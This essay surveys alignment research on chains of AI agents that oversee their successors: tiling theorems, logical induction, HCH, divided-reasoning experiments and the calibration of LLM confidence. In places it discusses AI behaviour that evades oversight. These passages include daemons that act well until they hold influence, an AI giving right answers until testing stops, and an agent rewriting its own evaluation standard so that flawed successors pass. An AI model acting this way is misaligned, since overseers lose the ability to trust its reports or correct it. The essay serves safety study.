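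Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, and gave some partial solutions. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver summarises two of them. Each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a level fixed at the start. So the chain of trust can continue forever, although every agent still needs a different theory from the one before.

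Unlimited trust in a later self's proofs can also lead to what MIRI calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Today it reasons that its later self will wait only if that self has proved that somebody will eventually press the button, and that whatever its later self proves is true. It concludes that it can safely wait until tomorrow. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. Löb's theorem blocks this argument, so researchers looking for a way around the theorem must avoid allowing the argument again.

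Weaver suggests an easier problem, in which the second agent may think but not act. A[1] could then report what it had proved about the dam while A[0] kept control of the gates. In the simplest case, A[1] would hand over the whole proof and A[0] would check each line, which requires no general claim about T. For an AI that rewrites itself, Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its code it may change. Such limits are a sensible way to use a capable agent that people don't fully trust, but the plan is supposed to justify giving the successor power of its own, and they avoid that step.

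### Replacing proofs with probabilities

Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent doesn't need to be certain that its successor's conclusions are true, and might accept that they are very likely true. But it still has to reason about its own beliefs, which can lead to paradoxes. Suppose G is the sentence "I give G a probability below 1". If the agent gives G a probability below 1 and knows this, it should be certain of G. But if it is certain of G, G is false.

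Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a way around this in 2013, called probabilistic reflection. They proved that an agent can consistently know its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. If the agent's probability for a sentence is strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it is. In the example, the agent gives G a probability of exactly 1 but believes that the probability is slightly less than 1. The error is smaller than any positive number, so it makes no practical difference. However, no real computer could run the system they describe.

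*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, describes an algorithm that a computer could in principle run to give probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm simulates a market in which simple programs trade shares in these claims. A share pays a dollar if the claim is true, and its price is the algorithm's probability for the claim. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This rules out obvious and lasting flaws in the probabilities, because some program could exploit such a flaw forever.

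Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner comes to trust its future self. Roughly, for any claim φ and any probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

For example, a reasoner might give a 10% probability to the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7. If it learned only that it would be more than 90% confident of this next year, it should be at least about 90% confident now. It doesn't have to know how its later self will reach that conclusion, so this is a form of Vingean reflection. This approach also avoids Löb's theorem, because the reasoner treats its later self as well calibrated rather than infallible.

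This is probably the best mathematical model so far of what each agent in the chain would need to believe about the next. But the inequality holds only in the long run. The error shrinks toward zero, but there is no useful limit on how large it is at first. As Demski and colleagues point out, the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The result also concerns a later stage of the same algorithm, whereas A[1] might reason quite differently from A[0]. It covers only the later stage's beliefs, not its actions. Sam Eisenstat has extended it to actions, but that proof assumes the agent already knows what would have happened if it had acted differently, which is itself a hard problem.

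### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Recent work on tiling has concentrated on actions. An agent may want to change its later self if the two disagree about the best thing to do. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

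½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories will then refuse, and before the toss it would therefore want to alter itself so that it pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. An agent that follows this theory pays without needing to alter itself first.

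Demski and colleagues first prove a tiling result for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to everything it might ever observe. They assume a fair environment, in which the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as a policy that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short but not very useful, because an agent that has chosen all its actions in advance doesn't have to trust a later self that it can't predict.

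They then consider an agent that makes one choice at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. It would do better if it could modify itself to press green both times.

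Demski and colleagues prove that if there are no such coordination problems and a few other assumptions hold, this agent won't strictly prefer to modify itself either. Suppose it could force its later self to take some action. By the fairness assumption, forcing the action is worth the same as only pretending to force it, if the later self takes that action anyway. So forcing it can't be worth more than letting the later self take the best action available. The agent knows that its later self will choose by the same rule, so it expects to gain nothing from interfering. It doesn't have to know which action the later self will choose, so its trust is Vingean.

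They acknowledge weaknesses in this result. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not lead to further modifications, whereas the plan involves agents that build agents. The agent must also estimate how well its later self will do as accurately as if it knew what that self would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note on the proof, observes that if this estimate is wrong by at most ε, the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow. For a full tiling result, the errors would have to shrink to zero for all possible modifications at once as the agent learned.

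Demski has since published a follow-up, *Communication & Trust*. In his January 2026 *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, he calls it an incremental improvement. The earlier proof had a special class of self-modifying actions that were certain to work. The new paper more realistically treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own thinking.

All of this concerns whether an agent will preserve what it already has, but the plan depends at least as much on whether people have good reason to trust an AI that doesn't think as they do. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, describes an attempt to model this with two logical inductors. One represents human progress in science and philosophy, the other represents an AI's progress, and Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second. He hopes the answer will eventually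 lead to advice for people who build AI systems, though he and his colleagues say that tiling theorems are still a long way from yielding much practical advice.

### Does each change need near-certainty?

In 2018 Zhu, who also wrote the FAQ on Christiano's plan, argued that an AI that repeatedly improves itself would need something close to a proof. He used the term "zero-shot reasoning" for the ability to get new and complicated reasoning right on the first attempt and know that it is right. People can do this in mathematics, especially when software checks their proofs, but elsewhere they usually need several tries.

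Zhu doubted that extreme caution could replace proof, because people can't look for mistakes in their blind spots. Intel's engineers cared a great deal about correct arithmetic, but the company still sold Pentium chips that sometimes divided wrongly. Zhu gave the example of a plan with 20 parts that must all work. If each part has a 99.9% chance of working, the plan has a 98% chance. If three of the parts really have an 80% chance because of problems nobody considered, the plan's chance falls to about 50%.

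He imagined an AI that would act for a while, re-evaluate its plans and itself, and act again, perhaps millions of times, rather than one that makes a single plan for a billion years and follows it blindly. Any of these re-evaluations could introduce a critical error. If such errors are permanent, an AI that re-evaluates itself a million times has a 99% chance of avoiding them only if the risk each time is no more than about 1 in 100 million. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million independent tests without a failure.

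Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most errors in a capable system make it work a little worse without making it dangerous. For example, OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2 played well despite a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25. He thought a sensible AI would test a change on a copy of itself in a safe environment and undo it if necessary. He also thought people should build an AI that helps them and keeps learning from them what they want. They could then correct it along the way, and wouldn't need an AI that could pursue their values for a billion years without help.

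This answers Zhu's calculation if errors are visible and reversible, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of an error is acceptable when somebody will fix it the next day. Zhu agreed that human input would probably be enough for less ambitious AI. He put the chance that people need a formal theory of zero-shot reasoning at about 20% for an AI capable of a pivotal act (an act that could bring the immediate danger from AI under control) and about 85% for knowably safe AI that improves itself very rapidly. In the second case, he was thinking of an AI that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thought within hours, which would leave people no time to correct it. Much of his disagreement with Shah was about speed, since Shah thought it extraordinarily unlikely that the first human-level AI would think that fast.

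They also disagreed about "daemons", processes inside an AI that come to pursue aims of their own. Zhu worried that a daemon might exploit a small bug to take control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes why daemons could arise in any real agent, since it is a physical system whose parts can work at cross purposes. Testing on a copy gives weaker evidence against daemons than against ordinary bugs, because a daemon might behave well until it had more influence. But Shah pointed out that formal rigour doesn't solve this by itself. Solomonoff induction, the best-known mathematical ideal of prediction, has strong guarantees and still seems to be open to daemons. Zhu accepted that daemons need research of their own, though he thought formal reasoning might help against some of them.

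### Changing the judge

Another commenter asked whether an AI would realise that it needed a theory of self-modification before it gained the ability to change itself. If it didn't, it could make changes that each seemed worth the risk, even though a policy of accepting such risks seemed likely to lead to disaster. It might also think that a change affected only its actions, and expect its later self to notice and fix any problem, when the change had also removed its later self's reason to object. The commenter gave a real example, Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules. It sometimes crippled itself this way, and its programmer had to notice and restart it.

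Shah thought this made the AI less sensible than a person. If someone gave him a tool for altering his own mind and he didn't understand it, he would do a lot of research first or leave it alone. That is a good reply for most changes, but it depends on what the agent is changing. Koch's *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?* (2026) distinguishes a low-level rule, a rule that controls other rules, and the norm a system uses to evaluate its own revisions. The AI at the dam could change how it forecasts rain, or when it runs a forecast, and then compare the results with the actual weather. But if it changes how it scores forecasts, so that only false alarms count against them, it will prefer a forecaster that never predicts a flood, and that forecaster will pass every later test. Testing the change on copies doesn't help, because the agent judges the copies by the new standard.

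Developers can try to prevent this by keeping the standard fixed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a system that can change only a small add-on to a frozen language model and the software around it. The system accepts a change only if a statistical test certifies it, and all the tests share a fixed error budget. For example, a 1% budget could allow the first change a 0.5% chance of error, the second 0.25%, and so on, so that the total stays below 1% however many changes follow. This comes close to what Zhu wanted, without requiring a proof. But the tests can only select among things the frozen model can already do, whereas each agent in the chain is supposed to be more capable than the last.

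The part of the agent that needs to stay fixed may also be hard to find. Shah himself didn't expect a capable AI to have a separate component for correcting its course, just as a human brain doesn't have one. If he is right, developers can't freeze the agent's judgement and let everything else improve. They would have to keep the standard for judging successors outside the agent, with overseers who can still apply it to each one.

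They could also make fewer changes. In an earlier discussion of the Löbian obstacle, one participant imagined a person running as software who wanted to alter her own mind a billion times, relying on ordinary human reasoning. The participant expected her either to end up with very different values or to work out how confident she needed to be in each change and stop long before the billionth. Stopping could make a self-improving AI lose a race, but the chain only has to reach an agent that people can trust. If it can do that in a dozen careful steps, the risk at each step can be far higher than 1 in 100 million.

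## Whether great insights can be reached by small steps

A dozen careful steps are enough only if they lead to every idea the agents need along the way. Suppose A[7] can't check A[8] without a theory of how trained networks come to have goals, and nobody has thought of that theory yet. It isn't obvious that A[7] will think of it just by working a little longer than A[6] did.

Premise 5 is that small steps can reach every competence the plan needs. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* supports it with the claim that all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones. If that is true, an agent that can take the easier steps can reach the difficult insights, given enough time, notes and copies of itself.

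### A person who can consult copies of himself

Christiano's idealised version of such an agent is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes Hugh, who has a question-answering machine that gives the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine too. So Hugh can ask a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano considers this his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he says it has plenty of problems.

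A commenter explained how this could work for a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller results, so he asks a copy of himself to prove each one. The copies split their tasks in the same way until each task is one that a copy can do himself. They then pass the proofs back up to Hugh. This works only if each task is smaller than the one it came from, because if every copy passes on the same task unchanged, nobody does any of the work.

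The definition also allows some strange solutions. For example, every copy might return a message so persuasive that whoever reads it returns the same message. This fits the definition because each copy does exactly what Hugh would do after reading the message. Christiano agreed that somebody has to rule out such cases rather than count on the method to avoid them.

In weak HCH, the copies can only ask and answer questions. In strong HCH, they can also talk to one another directly and use a shared memory, which according to the FAQ lets them carry out any computation a computer can. The difference matters when a task requires a lot of accumulated knowledge. If Hugh doesn't know calculus and wants to build a rocket, weak HCH will struggle, because each copy starts from what Hugh knows plus whatever fits into a question. Strong HCH could build up a library, with the copies working on it together.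 Zhu says in the FAQ that he is unsure how this would work in detail.

Nobody can build an infinite tree of people, so a commenter asked Christiano what a finite one could do. The tree would have ten levels, and each person would have one day and could ask the level below ten questions. That makes about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if people could also pass on references to stored material. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

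That reply addresses the central disagreement. The tree has three million years of labour, but nobody in it can spend more than a day learning what the others have found. Someone who thinks alone for a century also breaks problems into parts, but she still understands the earlier parts when she reaches the later ones.

### Two billion years of reflection

The FAQ calls an agent a universal reasoner if it can carry out any computation by reflecting for long enough. According to the FAQ, Christiano thinks that chimpanzees aren't universal but that most people above some threshold of intelligence are. Beyond the threshold, in his view, a cleverer person reaches an insight sooner, but everyone can reach it eventually.

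To make this more believable, the FAQ considers Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat stated it in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. The FAQ asks how long someone with an IQ of 120 would need to prove it if she knew only arithmetic:

- Someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years.
- Someone with an IQ of 160 could make as much progress in 100 years as the person with 180 makes in one.
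- The same exchange rate holds between 140 and 160, and between 120 and 140.

She would therefore need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion.

The exchange rates are guesses. IQ ranks people against one another, so a gap of 20 points isn't a fixed amount of ability, and there is no particular reason why every gap should multiply the time by the same factor. If the factor is 10, the proof takes 2 million years, and if it is 1,000, it takes 2 trillion, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. But any finite time is enough to show that a proof is possible in principle, so the argument fails only if some gap is impossible to cross.

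Whether such a gap exists depends on what makes one person better at mathematics than another. If the difference is speed, a slower person can make up for it completely with more time. If it is how much a person can keep in mind, writing things down makes up for part of it. Hardly anyone can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their head, but most people can do it on paper. It is less clear that notes can replace the ability to notice that two distant subjects are connected, since a person has to know what to write down.

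Yudkowsky asked how any number of agents that each run for one day, and can learn algebra by the evening, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain the technique well enough for a non-mathematician to use it in a design. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for only a day would ever invent the wheel. Christiano expected that this kind of system could do things that seemed even harder to him, and he wanted to settle the question with experiments on simpler tasks.

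Computational universality doesn't answer Yudkowsky. The agents could always follow the instructions of a program that invents the technique, but they would understand the technique no better than the person in Searle's room understands Chinese. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that humans fundamentally can't understand. Christiano defines a stronger property there, under which a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He thinks the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property. An overseer needs it because its successor may have got an idea from training rather than from a chain of steps that anyone wrote down.

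The ladder also assumes that the thinker keeps what she has learned. If each year she learns one unit and loses a fraction λ of what she knows, her knowledge levels off at 1/λ units. If she loses 1% a year, she will never have more than 100 years' worth of progress, even after 2 billion years. Good records would greatly reduce the loss, but they would also preserve her mistakes, and she might spend a million years building on one.

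The FAQ supports the figure of 2,000 years by pointing out that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But there were thousands of them, with teachers and rivals who corrected them and problems from astronomy and engineering to work on. The history is therefore good evidence of what a civilisation of such people can do, but weaker evidence of what one of them could do alone with arithmetic.

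### From possible to practical

Even if the small steps are sound, they would take a person 2 billion years. A million copies of an AI, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do that much work in 20 years, but only if they could all work at the same time. If just 0.1% of the work had to be done one step after another, that part would take 20,000 years.

Distillation helps more than extra copies do. The factors of 100 multiply on the ladder because the thinker never gets cleverer, whereas each step in the chain of agents produces a better thinker for the next. Suppose that 100 years of work at the level of IQ 140 are enough to train an agent that thinks at that level. Agents at 120 would need 10,000 years to produce that work. Agents at 140 would need another 10,000 to produce training data for 160, and agents at 160 another 10,000 for 180. With the final 2,000 years for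 the proof, the total is 32,000 years instead of 2 billion. A million copies working at ordinary human speed might do most of that in a few weeks.

These numbers are as rough as the FAQ's, but they show why no one in the chain has to think for millions of years. They also show that the agents at each step have to produce some work of the next level. If a certain kind of insight never appears in their work, there are no examples of it to train on.

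Being able to have an insight is also different from knowing how to look for it. Very simple machines can run any program if they have enough memory, but somebody still has to write the program. Similarly, an agent may cross the threshold for general reasoning and still need a lot of trial and error, or the equivalent of a culture, to find ways of thinking that work. The FAQ's claim that every insight can be reached by a path of easy steps could be true even though almost all such paths don't lead to an insight.

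### The case for compelling insights

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks that hard scientific problems usually require a key insight that its discoverer can explain in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners don't have to believe that it solves the problem, but they should easily see that it would be a big insight if true. His best examples are Einstein's insights that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. He also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that one sign of a false proof of a famous conjecture in computing is that the paper doesn't clearly explain how it gets past the barriers that defeated earlier attempts.

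Ngo applied this test to several approaches to alignment. One candidate insight was that people can supervise a complex task better if they break it down. He found this less compelling over time, because people already break things down whenever they evaluate anything. The hard part would be saying how to break down the task, and he didn't think researchers had made much progress on that.

None of this directly contradicts the FAQ, because an idea that is easy to explain as a great insight once somebody has it can still be the last of a long series of small ones. Ngo's other reason for thinking that alignment needs large insights is harder to reconcile with the FAQ. He thinks that optimization towards general intelligence also pushes towards misalignment by default, and that people who look for a way around this without a powerful idea to guide them are more likely to find a proposal whose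 flaw they can no longer see than a real exception.

Suppose agents generate many proposals for aligning their successors, and one in a thousand would work. Their reviewers accept every proposal that works, but they also accept 1% of those that don't. For every working proposal they accept, they accept about ten that fail, so an accepted proposal has roughly a 9% chance of working. Generating a million more proposals doesn't change that figure. To raise it, the agents and reviewers need either a much better check or an idea that makes working proposals more common.

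Ngo grants that alignment may turn out to be more of an engineering problem. If people scale up existing methods cautiously enough, they might get aligned AIs that can solve the full problem for them. He thinks Yudkowsky would agree with most of his argument but not with this concession.

Some who replied thought Ngo's test was too strict. One argued that scientists reach compelling insights through ideas that look clumsy or wrong, and that anyone who applied the test early would discard those ideas. Insights also look more compelling once people are used to the theory that came out of them. Ngo liked this objection and said he would think about how to rephrase his argument. He most wanted researchers to say whether they thought they had an insight that could solve the problem or were just following their best lead.

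Eric Drexler, whose own model of AI development was among those Ngo had criticised, objected that alignment is engineering rather than science. Engineers went from vacuum tubes to modern chips by improving and combining many components, and he thinks it would be a mistake to ask which part solved the hard problem. This describes chips well, because when a faulty chip gives a wrong answer, its makers can see the error and try again. A misaligned AI, however, might have a reason to give right answers until its overseers stop testing it.

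### Turing and the quantum

Ngo named Turing machines and quantum mechanics among the possible counterexamples to his view. They are useful cases because small steps worked differently in each.

In 1936 Alan Turing wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic was provable. To answer this, he had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure was. He considered a person calculating with pencil and paper, who sees only a few symbols at a time, has a finite number of states of mind and follows fixed rules. He then described a machine that works the same way. Ngo says that a reader could understand the whole construction and still wonder whether it was interesting or just a complicated mess, at least until Turing had used it for something.

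Much of this story supports the FAQ's position. Georg Cantor had already invented the kind of argument Turing used to show that no such procedure exists, and Kurt Gödel had shown how to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Alonzo Church independently reached the same conclusion as Turing in the same year, so anyone who knew the field well could probably have reached it. Each step of Turing's proof is also small enough to check.

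Turing defined calculation as what his machines can do. No proof can show that this definition captures everything people mean by calculation, because what people mean isn't a mathematical object. Gödel hadn't accepted Church's definition, which turned out to be equivalent, but Turing's convinced him because it started from what a person does when calculating. So although almost all of the work came in small steps that anyone could check, accepting the definition took a judgement that the formal argument couldn't supply.

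Quantum theory began with a formula that fitted the data. In 1900 Max Planck was trying to explain how the light from a hot object depends on its temperature. He could derive the right formula if he assumed that energy came in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a very small constant. He later called this an act of desperation. Einstein treated the packets as real in 1905, and Niels Bohr used a related rule in 1913 to explain the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. The general theory didn't arrive until 1925. Bohr's picture of electrons moving in orbits was wrong, but it led to the next idea.

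Physicists made progress for a quarter of a century without a compelling account of what they were doing, which counts against the view that the insight has to come first. They could do this because they had precise measurements to check their guesses against. If a guess put the lines of the hydrogen spectrum in the wrong place, everyone could see it within weeks. A chain of agents could make progress by the same trial and error on problems that give such clear answers. This wouldn't work for predicting how a successor will behave once nobody can correct it, because the measurement would come too late to act on.

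### Finding an insight and checking it

An agent may be able to check an insight that it couldn't have reached itself. Wiles needed about seven years to prove Fermat's last theorem, which no one else had managed in more than three centuries. Referees found a gap in his first version within months, and he took another year to repair it with his former student Richard Taylor. Mathematicians can also write a proof in a language that lets a computer check it line by line, which requires no insight even if finding the proof did.

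This is a large concession to the plan, because it means the overseers don't have to reach every insight by small steps, as long as somebody reaches it and the overseers can verify it by small steps. A[7] could even get the missing theory from an A[8] that it doesn't trust yet, provided the theory comes with a proof that can be checked in small steps.

This kind of check helps with only some of the problems in a chain, because it requires an exact statement. Some questions in alignment can be stated exactly. The tiling results of Demski and colleagues, and Hudson's theorem about corrigible goals, are ordinary mathematics once one accepts the definitions. An AI that claims to have found a flaw in a successor can also show the input that triggers it, and anyone can run the successor on that input. The claim that no such input exists is far harder to check, because nobody can try every input.

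Other questions resemble Turing's definition. A computer can verify that an agent satisfies some formal version of corrigibility, but not that the formal version is what people want from an agent they can't control. If the formal version leaves something out, every later agent will inherit the omission, even if the proof is perfect.

Researchers are trying to move questions from the second group into the first. The Alignment Research Center wants to treat how often a model will cause a catastrophe as a quantity to estimate. The estimate would have to stay accurate even when developers train the model against it. If someone found such a method, mathematicians could check its guarantees. But the plan also calls for a mathematically exact function that measures how good a model's outputs are, even if it is too slow to use in practice. Someone has to decide whether that function scores the right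 things highly, and this decision doesn't break down into steps that a machine can check.

Where no check of this kind exists, people face an unpleasant choice. Christiano has described an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design based on a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up whatever only such arguments could achieve.

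### Experiments on divided reasoning

Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how people can divide up thinking, tested whether judges who each see only one step of an argument about a film review can tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against it. At least four judges then rated each step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument, and an argument passed only if all of its steps did.

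When the judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. When they saw the full arguments, and the researchers chose a pass mark afterwards to keep out false claims, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. That made it right about 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But the result was fragile, since judges disagreed widely about the same step and a different way of combining their ratings lowered the accuracy to 55%.

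The judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It was true, as the subclaims stated, that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the excitement was about its artistic view of history rather than its politics. The judges didn't notice that the claim didn't follow from the subclaims, and the opposing expert could only answer with quotations, none of which pointed this out. In another case, the review made it clear that a group of characters weren't of high-school age, but the evidence was scattered through the text and wouldn't fit into one short quotation.

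For eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting, judges hadn't noticed that important evidence was missing. An overseer who examines a new theory in small pieces could easily make the same mistake, since no single piece shows that another is missing. Ought proposed letting the opposing expert explain objections in words and using larger arguments with simpler steps, but hadn't yet tested these changes.

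The same organisation also had people try to solve programming puzzles in relays. Each person worked for about five minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it on. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of the whole approach, says a participant told him that people spent most of their time catching up and repeated one another's work. Eventually, the participant said, somebody would ignore the document and solve the puzzle alone in five minutes, usually the same person each time.

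Wentworth thinks anyone with experience of companies should expect this. Assembly lines show that people can divide some problems, but the plan needs a way to divide nearly all of them, because a single part that nobody can divide may spoil the rest. He points out that a business owner who is also a contract expert will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to close that gap.

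Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, doubted that the comparison with companies was fair, because economists mostly think organisations are inefficient because their members have different interests, whereas copies of one person want the same thing and cost nothing to add. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also thinks that in a very large tree, the messages that reach the top will be the ones people most want to pass on, whether or not they are true.

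These experiments are decent evidence that dividing up reasoning is hard for people who are new to it and have a few minutes each. They are much weaker evidence about agents that could work for days, read a shared library in seconds and train on millions of attempts at dividing tasks. The participants also had no way to improve from one round to the next, and that kind of improvement is the main source of progress in Christiano's plan.

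Ought could count its judges' mistakes only because its experts had read the whole reviews. When A[8] proposes a theory that A[7] and its human supervisors have never considered, nobody will have the knowledge needed to count mistakes this way.

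## Knowing the limits of one's own judgement

Overseers who can't judge a new theory are still fairly safe if they know they can't. They can refuse to approve A[8], ask for more time or find someone who understands the subject. The danger is that they mistakenly think they can judge it. Corrigibility has the same weakness, because an agent that asks its overseer when it is unsure is safe only if it can tell when it is unsure.

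*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) defines metacognition as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

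Daphne needs several skills to do this well. Her confidence has to match how often she is right. She has to notice when a patient is unlike those she has treated before. If her colleague asks why she suspects a particular disease, she has to give her real reasons, not just ones that sound good. She also has to act on her doubts by stopping, asking or trying another method. A doctor may have some of these skills but not others, for example if she knows she is out of her depth but carries on anyway.

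### Asking whenever confidence is below 95%

Suppose A[7] has to decide whether each of 10,000 changes to A[8] is safe. It decides alone if it is at least 95% confident, and otherwise it asks its overseer. This rule makes sense if a mistake costs 20 times as much as a question. With confidence p, deciding alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, where C is the cost of a mistake. If a question costs Q and always gets the right answer, the agent should ask whenever

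p < 1 − Q/C,

and for C = 20Q the right-hand side is 95%.

Of the 10,000 changes, 9,000 are of a familiar kind. A[7] is 99% confident about 8,000 of these and 80% confident about the other 1,000. The remaining 1,000 changes are unfamiliar, and A[7] would judge only 70% of them correctly. If its confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident and so on, it decides 8,000 cases alone and gets 80 of them wrong. It asks about the other 2,000, including every unfamiliar one.

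Now suppose A[7] is still calibrated on familiar changes but is 97% confident about the unfamiliar ones, although it is still right about only 70% of them. It asks half as many questions and makes 380 mistakes instead of 80.

Its overseers could easily miss this. A test on familiar changes would not reveal it. Even in a representative sample of the decisions A[7] made alone, average confidence would be 98.8% and accuracy 95.8%, which looks like a minor fault. But each agent in the chain does less familiar work than the last. If A[8] has the same fault, and half of the decisions it makes alone are unfamiliar, it gets 15.5% of all the decisions it makes alone wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the general point that a model with uncalibrated confidence isn't really abstaining below its threshold, however often it abstains.

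Calibration isn't enough either. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. An agent also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

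### How well models predict their own success

On some sets of questions, the best models are now about as well calibrated as a person. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.9 for the older Claude Sonnet 4, and 5.3 for the one person who took the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was less well calibrated in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). It gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Under the 95% rule, it would rarely have asked for help. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

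In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unresolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that had already been settled or were not clearly stated, and the model spent about three weeks on the other 87. Its stated chances implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled nine.

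| Stated chance of success | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model often mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof, but its estimates were still informative (AUROC 0.71). The 95% rule would have worked here, because the model would have asked about every problem. With a 75% threshold, it would have gone ahead with 17 problems and settled four of them. Overseers can therefore partly make up for overconfidence by setting a stricter threshold, if they know how overconfident the agent is.

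A chain also needs agents that can judge finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) gave three models 100 software tasks, then asked a second copy of each model how likely each solution was to be correct. The copies of GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of the solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance level, so the copies could barely tell good solutions from bad ones. Copies that had seen only the task did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. In one case, a copy that hadn't seen the solution estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. Another copy, which saw the plausible-looking code, estimated 82%, but the code failed.

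Asking the copies to look for bugs lowered their estimates. In one case, the estimate for a faulty solution fell from 85% to 25% because the copy found that the program would still leave out a field it was supposed to return. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by about as much for solutions that worked as for those that didn't. Kaddour and colleagues could make this model's estimates almost perfectly calibrated by rescaling them to fit known results. Rescaling doesn't help the model tell good solutions from bad ones, so it would give most of them roughly a 35% chance of working and, under the 95% rule, ask about all of them.

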